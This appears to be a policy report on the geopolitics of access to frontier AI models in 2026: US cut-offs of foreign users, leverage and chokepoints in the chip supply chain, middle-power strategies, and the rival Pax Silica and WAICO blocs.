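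This caution has some historical support. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a new military technology favours the states that can pay for it and reorganise their forces around it, which are not always the states that invented it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japan used it most effectively in the Second World War.

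Cyberattacks and codebreaking don't require factories, so a state could turn a lead in AI models into real power in these areas within days. Codebreaking would be especially valuable because a victim that doesn't know about it has no reason to change its encryption. But a state that reads its enemy's messages still has to fear missiles on submarines it cannot find. A lead in AI would upset the balance between nuclear powers only if it let one side find those submarines or reliably stop their missiles, and a lead of a few months seems unlikely to allow either.

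A smaller lead might matter more between neighbours. The countries named in Project Glasswing's expansion included India but not Pakistan, which the United States designated a major non-NATO ally in 2004. If Indian companies can find and repair flaws in their power networks that Pakistani companies cannot find or repair in theirs, Pakistan becomes easier to attack than India in a crisis. Pakistan could make up some of the difference with Chinese models.

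## Access as leverage, and how states guard against it

A government that can withhold a useful model can demand something in return for supplying it. The United States made no such demand of other governments when it barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but many took the order as a warning. Such a threat works best on a country with no good substitute for the best models. It also gives every other country a reason to find a substitute, so the United States may not be able to use it often.

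### Watching a network and shutting others out

International businesses tend to route their traffic through a few central organisations because it is cheaper. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that a state with authority over one of these hubs can use it against others. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines the result as a bargaining advantage that an actor gets from its position in a network.

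The state can read what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every cell. It can also cut someone off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment instructions. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A bank that leaves SWIFT can no longer easily reach the others, so hardly any leave. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

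A state can make little use of its authority over a hub without laws and agencies to exercise it. In 2019 the US government could collect vast amounts of internet traffic because so much of it passed through American cables and companies, but it had no institution that could order those companies to cut other countries off.

Frontier models fit this theory fairly well. The hubs are a handful of American companies, and in June the Commerce Department found a way to close one of them to foreigners, though its legal grounds were weak. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies the same theory to the large cloud providers. Washington may gain even more from watching foreign users than from excluding them. A foreign ministry that drafts its negotiating position with Claude sends the draft to an American company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators with a warrant can obtain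 data that such a company holds abroad. If Washington cuts the ministry off, it loses the chance to see those drafts.

The fit is poorer in one respect, because AI customers can switch suppliers independently. A bank in Lagos needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but it can move from Claude to Gemini or Kimi whatever other banks use, once it has retested its software. AI is concentrated in a few companies mainly because training a frontier model costs so much. Farrell and Newman exempt oil from their theory because it has many sellers and no single point of control, and the market for ordinary AI work is beginning to resemble the oil market. Leverage from controlling access to AI should therefore fade faster than leverage from controlling payments, except where no other seller has anything comparable.

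### When a threat works

A government will give in to a threat only if the demand costs it less than the cut-off would. The cost of a cut-off depends on how much better the best model is than the best substitute, and for how long the country has to do without it:

loss = (yearly gain from the best model − yearly gain from the substitute) × years + cost of switching

In this example, a country has a $1 trillion economy and the best models raise its output by 3%. The table does not include the cost of switching.

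| Output lost without the best model | 18 days | 3 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (an open model does nearly as well) | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% (an open model gives two-thirds of the gain) | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |
| 3% (no usable substitute) | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $30 billion |

Suppose the US government tells this country to drop a tax on technology companies that raises $1 billion a year. Giving up the tax for ten years would cost $10 billion. A three-month cut-off costs less than that in every row, so the government should refuse, though doing so may be politically difficult. A year-long cut-off costs about as much as giving up the tax in the middle row, and more in the bottom row, where the government would probably give in.

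The government also has to believe the threat. If it thinks there is only an even chance that Washington will act, it should halve the figures. And it has to believe that giving in will preserve its access to the models and that Washington won't make another demand six months later.

A cut-off also costs American companies money. At Fable 5.2's list prices, 50 million light users in this country would pay about $5.5 billion a year, so a three-month cut-off would lose the companies about $1.4 billion in sales. They would lose much less if they were short of chips, because they could sell the same capacity to other customers. Lost trust could cost them more. If they sold $100 billion of AI a year abroad and one cut-off led customers who made up 5% of those sales to leave for good, they would lose $5 billion every year. These losses fall on the companies rather than on the officials who make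 the threat, which is why the companies' lobbying helps protect foreign countries.

By this reasoning, the easiest country to pressure is a small, rich one that uses AI heavily, because it has a lot to lose and its business matters little to the supplier. Denmark fits that description better than India does. Poorer non-aligned states use AI less and often run open models already, so a threat to withhold frontier models would put less pressure on them than on many American allies.

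### How threats create substitutes

A substitute is a form of insurance, and governments will pay more for it if they think a cut-off is more likely. In the bottom row of the table, a year without American models costs a country $30 billion, or $10 billion if it has already installed and tested a good open model. That preparation is worth up to $200 million a year if the annual chance of such a cut-off is 1%, and up to $2 billion if the chance is 10%. A single threat could easily raise a cautious finance minister's estimate from 1% to 10%. Once the country has prepared, avoiding a cut-off is worth at most $10 billion in concessions, down from $30 billion.

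History offers some support for this. When Britain dominated undersea telegraph cables before the First World War, Germany invested in wireless. After Western politicians talked in 2014 of removing Russia from SWIFT, the Russian central bank built its own messaging system. Farrell and Newman report that the American decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, seems to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They thought the greatest danger to American power would come from allies who lost patience, because European states control important hubs themselves and can afford to build others.

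However, angry allies do not always follow through. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and threatened European companies that traded with Iran, Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel called INSTEX to avoid American banks. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023, because European companies did not want to risk their American business, regardless of their governments' views. Substitutes for American AI models should do better if they are good enough, since a hospital can switch to a Mistral model without the approval of its American customers or suppliers.

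### Reactions to the June cut-off

The June order tested only the second half of this argument, whether the shock of a cut-off made foreign governments pay for substitutes. Lutnick wanted concessions from Anthropic, and got them, but he asked nothing of France or Canada, so no foreign government could have ended the cut-off by giving in.

President Macron's first response, at the G7 summit on 17 June, was to warn American companies that they could drop in value if access to their models could be switched off like a light, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist". He also said that France would put more money into its own AI industry in case international cooperation failed.

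Macron had also spoken to Xi Jinping before the summit. In Osmonbekov (2026), *'Making China the elephant in the room'*, Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies interprets this as an attempt to show the Trump administration that France had other partners. But Europe also depends on China for the critical minerals in batteries and wind turbines. Pearl thought a sudden loss of either the minerals or the models could be catastrophic, which makes it risky for Europe to turn to China to escape American pressure. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Osmonbekov that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset".

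Canada's reaction was especially pointed because its government had received access to Mythos earlier the same month. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) found that Canadians were concluding both that middle powers should secure guaranteed access to foreign models and that relying on American technology was risky. The first conclusion leads a country to negotiate with American AI companies and the US government, while the second leads it to buy chips and hire engineers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call", though he has a commercial interest in that view because Cohere sells an alternative to American models.

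New public spending that clearly results from the June order is hard to find. Macron named no sum at the summit. The European Commission announced a package of measures to boost European AI that month, but before the order, and officials must have spent many months preparing it. Distrust of American technology companies was also growing in Europe well before Anthropic switched anything off. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, described the mood in June as "a desire to do something about it, whatever that is".

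This is weaker evidence for the theory than the speeches suggest. Budgets take time, though, and a government that had already planned to spend on AI may now spend more or spend differently. The cut-off also lasted only eighteen days and cost most users little, so governments had little reason to spend heavily on protection against a repeat. A longer cut-off would be the reason to spend, and governments disagree about how likely that is.

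### Leicht's forecast of rationed access

One of the more pessimistic forecasts came in May, before the June order. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *Cut Off* that access to frontier models would soon be scarce and selective, for three reasons that reinforce one another.

Security is the most familiar reason for restricting access. Developers fear misuse, and they also do not want a rival to distil a model before they have recovered its cost. Leicht adds another motive for the US government. If the NSA uses undisclosed software flaws to spy on others, it will want to know which of them a new model can find, and may want time to exploit them before anyone patches them.

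Leicht's more original argument is that scarce chips give foreign buyers less bargaining power than their market size suggests. Microsoft can sell another copy of Windows at almost no cost, so it wants every customer in the world. An AI company needs chips for every answer, so when chips are short, serving a bank in Milan means not serving one in Chicago. Falling prices don't remove the problem, because they make last year's model cheap while the newest one stays expensive, and a company may need the newest one if its competitor has it.

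His last reason is political. He expects that once officials control access to models for security reasons, they will use that control for other purposes. The Trump administration likes to negotiate by combining unrelated issues, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence in a trade dispute.

Events since May, above all the June order, have supported him on security and partly on politics. He also expected most customers to be left with limited products until the next generation of models was already on its way. That looks about right for hacking, but so far it has been too pessimistic about ordinary work, for which foreign companies can still buy as many Fable 5.2 tokens as they can afford.

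### Four scenarios for middle powers

How much a country should spend on protection depends on how the technology develops. Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil describe four scenarios, based on the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium. They recommend supply-chain leverage for the most dangerous one. For the other three, the last column of the table gives this report's own inference about which approach the two variables favour.

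| Scenario | Progress | Premium | Favoured strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold something in the supply chain that the United States needs |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adopt quickly and reorganise work around AI |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate a place among the approved users |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adopt where it pays, mostly with open models |

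In Chokepoint World, the United States can restrict access to its best models and has a strong motive to do so, because those models have become far more useful for hacking and war. Allies will lobby for access, at least for their government agencies. A country that supplies nothing important has little to bargain with, and it cannot build a substitute because the frontier advances faster than it can.

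If progress is fast but open models keep up, a threat to withhold American models loses most of its force, because everyone can get nearly the same technology. The countries whose companies and ministries change fastest benefit most. A government that funds a national frontier model would mostly waste its money, since it could download something similar.

If the premium is large but progress is slow, governments have more time. Access still matters a great deal, but models stay current for years, so a treaty or a long contract keeps its value. A pooled project also has its best chance of catching up in this scenario, because the frontier advances slowly. If progress is slow and the premium is small, AI is an ordinary technology, and a country can wait to see which uses prove worthwhile.

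The present seems to be a mixture of these scenarios. Progress is fast, but access to a frontier model matters little for translating letters and a lot for finding software flaws. The same country may therefore be in Transform or Die at its tax office and close to Chokepoint World at its cyber agency, and a single national AI strategy may not suit both. Politics also affects which scenario a country ends up in. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that how far great powers lock down their models will depend partly on whether they see AI as a military asset or an economic one.

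Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that supply-chain leverage is worth having in almost every future, and most of all in the worst one. They warn against waiting for certainty, noting that Taiwan had to invest in semiconductors in the early 1980s to hold its current position.

### National models

A moderately good national model costs less than people often suppose. Mistral released its open-weight Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 after training it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, three months on that many chips would cost about $19 million. The full bill is many times higher, because Mistral also has to pay for researchers, data and failed experiments. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. For that money, Europe has a company that can produce new models, install them on a ministry's own servers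 and send someone to fix them, but it doesn't have a frontier model. Mistral said Large 3 ranked sixth among open models at launch on a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

In 2025 South Korea set aside 530 billion won (about $390 million) for a competition among five teams to build domestic models that would reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones. In January 2026 the government eliminated two teams. One was Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen in its model. Using the component was sensible engineering because it worked and was free, but eliminating Naver also made sense if the purpose was to learn how to build every part at home. In most national projects, using what already works conflicts with learning to build it, and governments rarely say which they prefer.

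A national model adds capability only if it is better than the best model the country could download. If GLM-5.3 is as good as a Korean model, a ministry gains no general capability by using the Korean one, though it may get better Korean. The country also keeps a group of engineers who could make the next version if Beijing stopped releasing open models. Their skill is probably the most valuable thing South Korea has bought. South Korea could still lose it, because engineers who have no chips or customers leave for companies that do.

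None of these measures puts a state at the AI frontier. In *The Race Worth Winning*, which they wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation in February 2026, Leicht and Dean Ball argue that middle powers were never going to win the race to the frontier and should concentrate on adapting frontier AI to their own economies. Segal suggests in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI sovereignty may be unattainable, and that self-improving models could put the leaders out of reach.

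The case against a middle power trying to duplicate the frontier alone seems very strong, because training costs have risen so quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training a frontier model had been growing about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, if a country budgets to match today's frontier and takes two years to do it, the frontier will by then cost nearly six times as much. Copying what others have already worked out is cheaper than discovering it, but a country that relies on copying will necessarily remain behind.

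### Pooling money and customers

A group of countries could afford much more. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* gives his estimate that a joint frontier project by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years. This differs from the position he took with Ball in *Cut Off*, which doubted that middle powers could match the frontier today but already accepted that they would need to keep some ability to build.

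For the G7 without the United States, $125 billion a year is roughly 0.6% of combined output, less than governments spend on defence and many other things. But it is also less than a fifth of what five American companies expect to spend in 2026. Like Japan's Noetra project, the pool would depend on chips that Washington could delay. The finished model would also have to be kept in some country. If the weights were in France, Canada would have exchanged dependence on Washington for dependence on Paris. That is probably an improvement, but Canadian voters might wonder whether it was worth their share of the cost.

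Europe has built one large substitute of this kind, the Galileo satellite navigation system, partly because the American military controls GPS. Galileo cost about €10 billion and began offering services in 2016, more than a decade after the EU committed to it. It works well, and most new phones use it alongside GPS. An AI model delayed by ten years would have little value, however, because models become outdated much faster than satellite navigation does.

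Governments can pool their demand for AI models more cheaply than they can pool their laboratories. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others make binding, reciprocal commitments in public procurement. Japanese ministries might then buy from Mistral, and French ones might run a Korean model. Each company would get a larger market and could spend more on its next model, and no government would have to bet on a single joint project. The governments would have to accept second-best products for some work, and keep buying them even when American companies offered better models at a discount.

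Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also prefers small groups with complementary strengths to any attempt at independence. Chatham House, in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), wants Britain to help bring middle powers together. All such plans face reasonable objections. Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. A country that relies on Washington for its defence may hesitate to join a group meant to make its members less dependent on Washington. Coordination also won't build large data centres, and speakers at a Carnegie conference in May said that Europe's biggest problem was scale, above all in building them, according to Broadband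 Breakfast's *Europe’s ‘Middle Powers’ Face Structural Challenges in AI Race* (2026).

### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

Some middle powers control bottlenecks of their own in the chip supply chain. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI processors, and the American company Micron is a distant competitor. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography. Leicht recommends in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that countries build their economic and foreign policy around such bottlenecks.

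China has shown that this kind of leverage can work on the United States. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and chip-making equipment. Within a month the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese-owned companies. Both conditions for leverage were present, because China could bear the lost sales and American manufacturers had no quick substitute.

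A Dutch or Korean government is in a weaker position because carrying out a threat would harm one of its own largest companies and annoy the country that guarantees its security. The Netherlands also has limited control over ASML, whose machines contain American parts, including a light source ASML makes in San Diego. Washington has used this dependence for years to influence where ASML may sell.

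Some forms of leverage also work faster than others. The Commerce Department cut off access to Fable in an evening. If the Netherlands stopped shipping lithography machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they have, and American AI companies might not notice for a year. Stopping repairs and spare parts would hurt sooner. Allies could probably apply pressure fastest by withholding memory, because Nvidia cannot finish a processor without it and would run through its stocks within months. But South Korea would have to stop its most profitable export boom in decades, with American troops stationed on its soil. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes European controls on ASML's machines as an appealing "desperation move", which seems about right.

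Using a chokepoint also weakens it. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports of three chip-making materials to South Korea. Korean manufacturers quickly found other sources of one of them, hydrogen fluoride, and imports from Japan fell steeply. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023 without winning the dispute. Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to threaten to use its leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines are much harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride, so the leverage they provide should last longer, perhaps through more than one use.

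A state that controls a chokepoint may therefore do best to say very little about it. American officials know they rely on South Korean memory chips, and this may deter them from cutting South Korea off even if Seoul never threatens to retaliate. Most of the important links in the chip supply chain are in rich American allies and Taiwan, while Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya have no equivalent. If chokepoints turn out to decide who keeps access, allies will do better because of what they manufacture rather than what treaties they signed.

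### Adoption as protection and exposure

Faster adoption is the cheapest strategy, and it is useful even if nobody threatens to cut off access. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that in manufacturing, health care and shipping, a country can get most of the benefit from models that are near the frontier, as long as people use them.

It is less clear that adoption protects a country. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that heavy use makes it more expensive for AI companies to cut a country off. That is true, but it also makes the cut-off more expensive for the country. In the earlier example, companies would lose $5.5 billion in sales from a year-long cut-off, and the country would lose $10 billion even with an open model ready. If the country's use and gains both doubled, the companies would lose $11 billion and the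 country would lose $20 billion, widening the gap between their losses from $4.5 billion to $9 billion.

The economist Cristina Caffarra has made the harshest version of this objection. Leicht's essay *Alliance Engine* had proposed that Europe combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) compares this to the spider inviting the fly into its parlour. She expects European manufacturers to hand over what they know and become more dependent. In November, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) also attacked the idea that Europe should accept almost any terms on energy and building permits in return for access to frontier models.

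A company can use its data as leverage only once. If Siemens lets an American model train on thirty years of factory records, it cannot later withdraw what the model learned. But a contract can allow Siemens to use the model while forbidding the supplier to train on its data. A manufacturer can also build its software to run on several models and test it every few months on one it has downloaded. This takes engineers' time, but if access is cut off, a country that can switch within a week loses only the better model's extra performance, while the supplier loses a customer.

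### Paying for a guarantee

The remaining option, which Leicht proposes in *Cut Off*, is for allied governments to offer American companies cheap energy and quick permits for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. If a company broke the guarantee, the host government could cut the power to its data centre, leaving the company with an expensive building it couldn't use. If Washington ordered the company to break the guarantee, American investors would have a reason to complain.

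Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build, and that a country able to offer about a gigawatt in one to two years would have a good basis for requesting the same access as Americans. AI companies have reasons to be interested, including local opposition to data centres in the United States. A gigawatt running constantly uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year, so a discount of $30 per megawatt-hour would cost the host about $260 million annually. That is modest for a country like Canada and far less than the cost of a frontier project.

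The host would have leverage because it could cut power to an expensive data centre. If a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion and its equipment lasts five years, each month without power would waste more than $800 million. This leverage is limited because a contract cannot oblige an American company to break American law. If the Commerce Department sent another letter, the company would obey it and say it had no choice, and the host would have to decide whether to punish a firm that had been on its side. Anthropic's losses and the anger of American customers did not prevent the June order, though they may have helped to shorten it.

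Forethought also suggests that middle powers buy shares in the frontier companies. This makes sense as a hedge against being poor, since shareholders would receive part of the profits if AI companies capture most of the gains. It offers very little protection against being cut off, because a minority shareholder cannot overrule the Commerce Department either.

*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a second version of the same essay, proposes a harder bargain. It argues that if the United States refuses access that allies need for their security, they should stop sending it chips and be willing to turn to China. The threat would certainly get attention, but few allies could carry it out without losing American military protection, and China is preparing export controls of its own.

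The United Arab Emirates has come closest to securing guaranteed access, by hosting a huge American-backed campus. Chatham House says this kind of alignment gives a country speed, stability and the best technology, but leaves it few options if the superpower's priorities change. Washington retains leverage over the UAE because Emirati companies' permission to receive chips has an expiry date.

A treaty between governments would bind the party that gives the orders, so it should be worth more than a contract with a company. A government could still break it. Farrell and Newman open their article with the United States abandoning an agreement with Iran that its allies had helped to negotiate. No American administration is likely to promise never to restrict a dangerous model, and an ally that insisted on such a promise would probably get nothing.

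A notice period may be more attainable. The North Atlantic Treaty requires a member to give a year's notice before leaving. If the United States agreed to give allies even sixty days' warning before cutting off a model in general use, except in a real emergency, a ministry would have time to move its work to a substitute. The protection would depend largely on who decides what counts as a real emergency, since the Commerce Department thought it faced one in June.

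## Whether rival AI blocs are forming

A government that fears losing access to AI can also join a group. The United States launched Pax Silica, a group on AI supply chains, in December 2025, and China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. Neither group gives its members a right to use any model, and neither has visibly stopped a member from dealing with the other side. Washington has begun to say that countries must choose a side. Most states in between buy American chips, use both countries' models where it suits them, and want to continue.

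### What Pax Silica's members have agreed

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington. Other counts differ slightly, partly because they treat the EU and Taiwan differently. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* includes Taiwan in the group, while the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists it as a guest.

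The declaration, attached to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), commits its signers to very little. They encourage partnerships across the supply chain, from minerals and energy to "frontier foundation models". They intend to act against dumping and other unfair trade practices, and to cooperate in enforcing their respective rules on sensitive technology. The declaration sets no dues, deadlines or expulsion procedure. The signers will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but the declaration does not define a trusted partner.

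The Pax Silica group includes countries outside America's alliances. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 19 member countries besides the United States. Eleven are in NATO or have Pacific defence treaties with Washington, and the other eight include India, Kazakhstan and Qatar. Bean reports that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused, and inconsistent for leaving out Mexico and Canada, which is a NATO member. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the group, describes it as "very flexible" (IANS's *AI security* (2026)). Governments can join without changing their laws, which has presumably helped recruitment.

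In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). On 15 November, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration and proposed five working groups, including one on adopting advanced AI and one on technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the signers as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Only four of the nine countries that signed with the United States are its treaty allies. If Pax Silica has an inner circle, membership seems to depend at least as much on money, minerals and chips as on defence treaties.

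In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had appropriated or how much officials had spent. The most concrete project is a system for checking the origin of AI-related cargo and speeding approved shipments through customs, starting in Panama. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the department hopes to commit up to $50 million to it. The system could help companies get processors sooner, but it won't give government ministries access to Mythos.

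### What WAICO's members have agreed

On 17 June, as the G7 summit was ending in France, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join China's new organisation. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this invitation with the G7's discussion of access for trusted partners. The timing suited Beijing well, because Washington had cut off foreign users of Fable 5 five days earlier.

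Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries also signed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Vietnam, Iran, Georgia, Tanzania and four others followed two weeks later (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). None of the members named in these accounts is in NATO, but they are not all US adversaries, since Brazil and Pakistan are major non-NATO allies of the United States.

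Members aim to widen access to AI technology and services, harmonise technical standards and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists training and joint research for developing countries as the first priority. The organisation is also supposed to match countries that need something with countries that can supply it. For example, a Laotian health ministry that wants a diagnostic model might meet a Chinese company that makes one.

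The Chinese-led WAICO is on a firmer legal footing than the American-led Pax Silica, which has projects but no treaty. WAICO's treaty covers membership and decision procedures, and governments have to ratify it. China did so on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). It was the first of the 38 founding members to ratify, and the organisation was not yet fully operating, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

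### Whether joining brings access to models

Joining Pax Silica has brought no visible advantage in access to models. Britain and Japan had been members for six months when the June order cut them off from Fable 5. Nine more parties joined at a summit in Washington on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), and the order still applied to all nine that day.

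Anthropic's choice of partners for the Mythos Preview did not follow Pax Silica membership. The published list of partner countries included Canada, which is not a member, but not the Philippines, which is. Membership also does not guarantee preferential access to chips. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the next day the Commerce Department listed it as one of the five countries that need licences for advanced processors.

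The best argument for joining is that members can lobby from inside. A working group on AI adoption gives Indian and Emirati officials a regular meeting where they can ask for access, and Helberg has described the arrangement as a two-way street. This may help, but there is no public example yet of a country obtaining a model this way.

Governments also don't need to join WAICO to get Chinese models, because anyone can download Qwen or Kimi. Beijing's draft export rules could change this, since they would give members easier terms for some technology. If Chinese companies keep their strongest models off the internet and Beijing licenses them to WAICO members first, membership will start to matter for access. For now, a government that joins gets training, contacts and perhaps some influence over technical standards.

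### American packages and Chinese loans

Both governments use more than membership to attract other countries. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The US government chooses which packages to support, and can help with loans, loan guarantees, insurance and diplomacy. The companies still need any export licences the law requires.

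Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration must use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Their criticism concerns what economists call additionality. If officials support $10 billion of sales and buyers would have signed $9 billion of them without help, the programme has added $1 billion. A loan guarantee would make much more difference in Zambia or Senegal, where a hospital network may want the package but be unable to finance it, than in Abu Dhabi, where buyers can pay cash.

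Some overlap is hard to avoid, because companies propose the packages and prefer customers who can pay. But subsidised sales to rich customers do little to win over a poor state choosing between suppliers. Winter-Levy and Tawil published their article on 11 June, and the next evening Commerce barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. A finance minister considering a ten-year American package would have noticed that no guarantee covered the risk of being cut off.

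China's offer reaches more countries. Chan and Tang cite AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary, which found Chinese official grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. That is well over half of the roughly 130 such countries. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Bangladesh, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya are among the largest recipients.

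The figure needs some care because a project that "enables" AI might be a data centre or just a fast network connection, and the number of countries doesn't show how much money each received. A loan for cameras and servers in Lusaka also has to be repaid, even if the software disappoints. Still, the figure is evidence that Chinese finance was in place long before WAICO existed. That finance also goes to countries friendly with Washington, such as Kenya, a major non-NATO ally since 2024.

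Cheap models and loans can reinforce each other. A city that borrows from a Chinese bank to buy Huawei servers will probably run Qwen on them, because the supplier has already made the two work together. But African developers have switched to American models when those suited the job better, and a city can do the same if its servers allow it. The city is likely to be committed to the hardware and the debt for longer than to the model.

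### States with a foot in each camp

The State Department told Chan and Tang that no country could count as a trusted partner in Pax Silica if it was "substantively engaging" with efforts to promote "a competing vision" for AI. The Chinese embassy in Washington took a more generous tone, replying that AI "should not be owned by major countries". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes the difference in tone to China's need to recruit countries to build a coalition, while the United States already has a network of allies. He calls the countries they compete for "swing countries".

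Kazakhstan has joined both groups. It has minerals that AI hardware needs and cheap electricity for data centres. Its government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build a "data center valley". Local officials say that Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The figures are not comparable, since the first is a ceiling on future spending and the second is one year's actual investment. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, thinks the country benefits from both sides and is in a "very precarious spot". It has good reason to be cautious, because it borders both Russia and China and cannot easily tell either that it has chosen Washington.

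Indonesia joined WAICO, the Chinese group, but is not on The National's list of Pax Silica members. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said the country should be able to belong to both and "choose the best system". It has nickel and copper to offer. Despite its WAICO membership, its national language model, Sahabat-AI, is built on American open-weight models.

Singapore is the most awkward case for Washington. It helped found Pax Silica and Anthropic is opening an office there, but Singapore also says it is considering joining WAICO. In November 2025 its national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after earlier versions built on models from Meta and Google. Engineers seem to have chosen Qwen because it handled the region's languages well.

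**Saudi Arabia** appears on neither published list of members, but it combines the strongest AI exports of the United States and China. Its state-backed company Humain has permission to buy a large number of Nvidia chips, and in September unveiled a platform built on a Chinese company's open model.

Japan comes closest to being a committed member of the American camp. But Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, expects it to accept cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". Japanese companies have already used Chinese models, including ABEJA, a Tokyo firm that built a Japanese-language model on Qwen in early 2025.

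India joined Pax Silica in February and was among the ten signers in San Francisco. Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) presents that declaration as a response to competition with China, although Bureaucracy Times notes that the text does not name China. India has its own reasons to prefer American suppliers, since it has a border dispute with China and banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps in 2020. It has also kept older ties, including membership of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group led by China and Russia.

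| State | Group | Chips | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica and WAICO | Nvidia, in a planned project worth up to $10 billion | National language model built on Meta's Llama |
| Indonesia | WAICO | Nvidia; most buyers have needed a licence since November | National language model built on American open-weight models |
| Singapore | Pax Silica; considering WAICO | Nvidia; most buyers have needed a licence since November | American closed models; regional language models built on American and Chinese ones |
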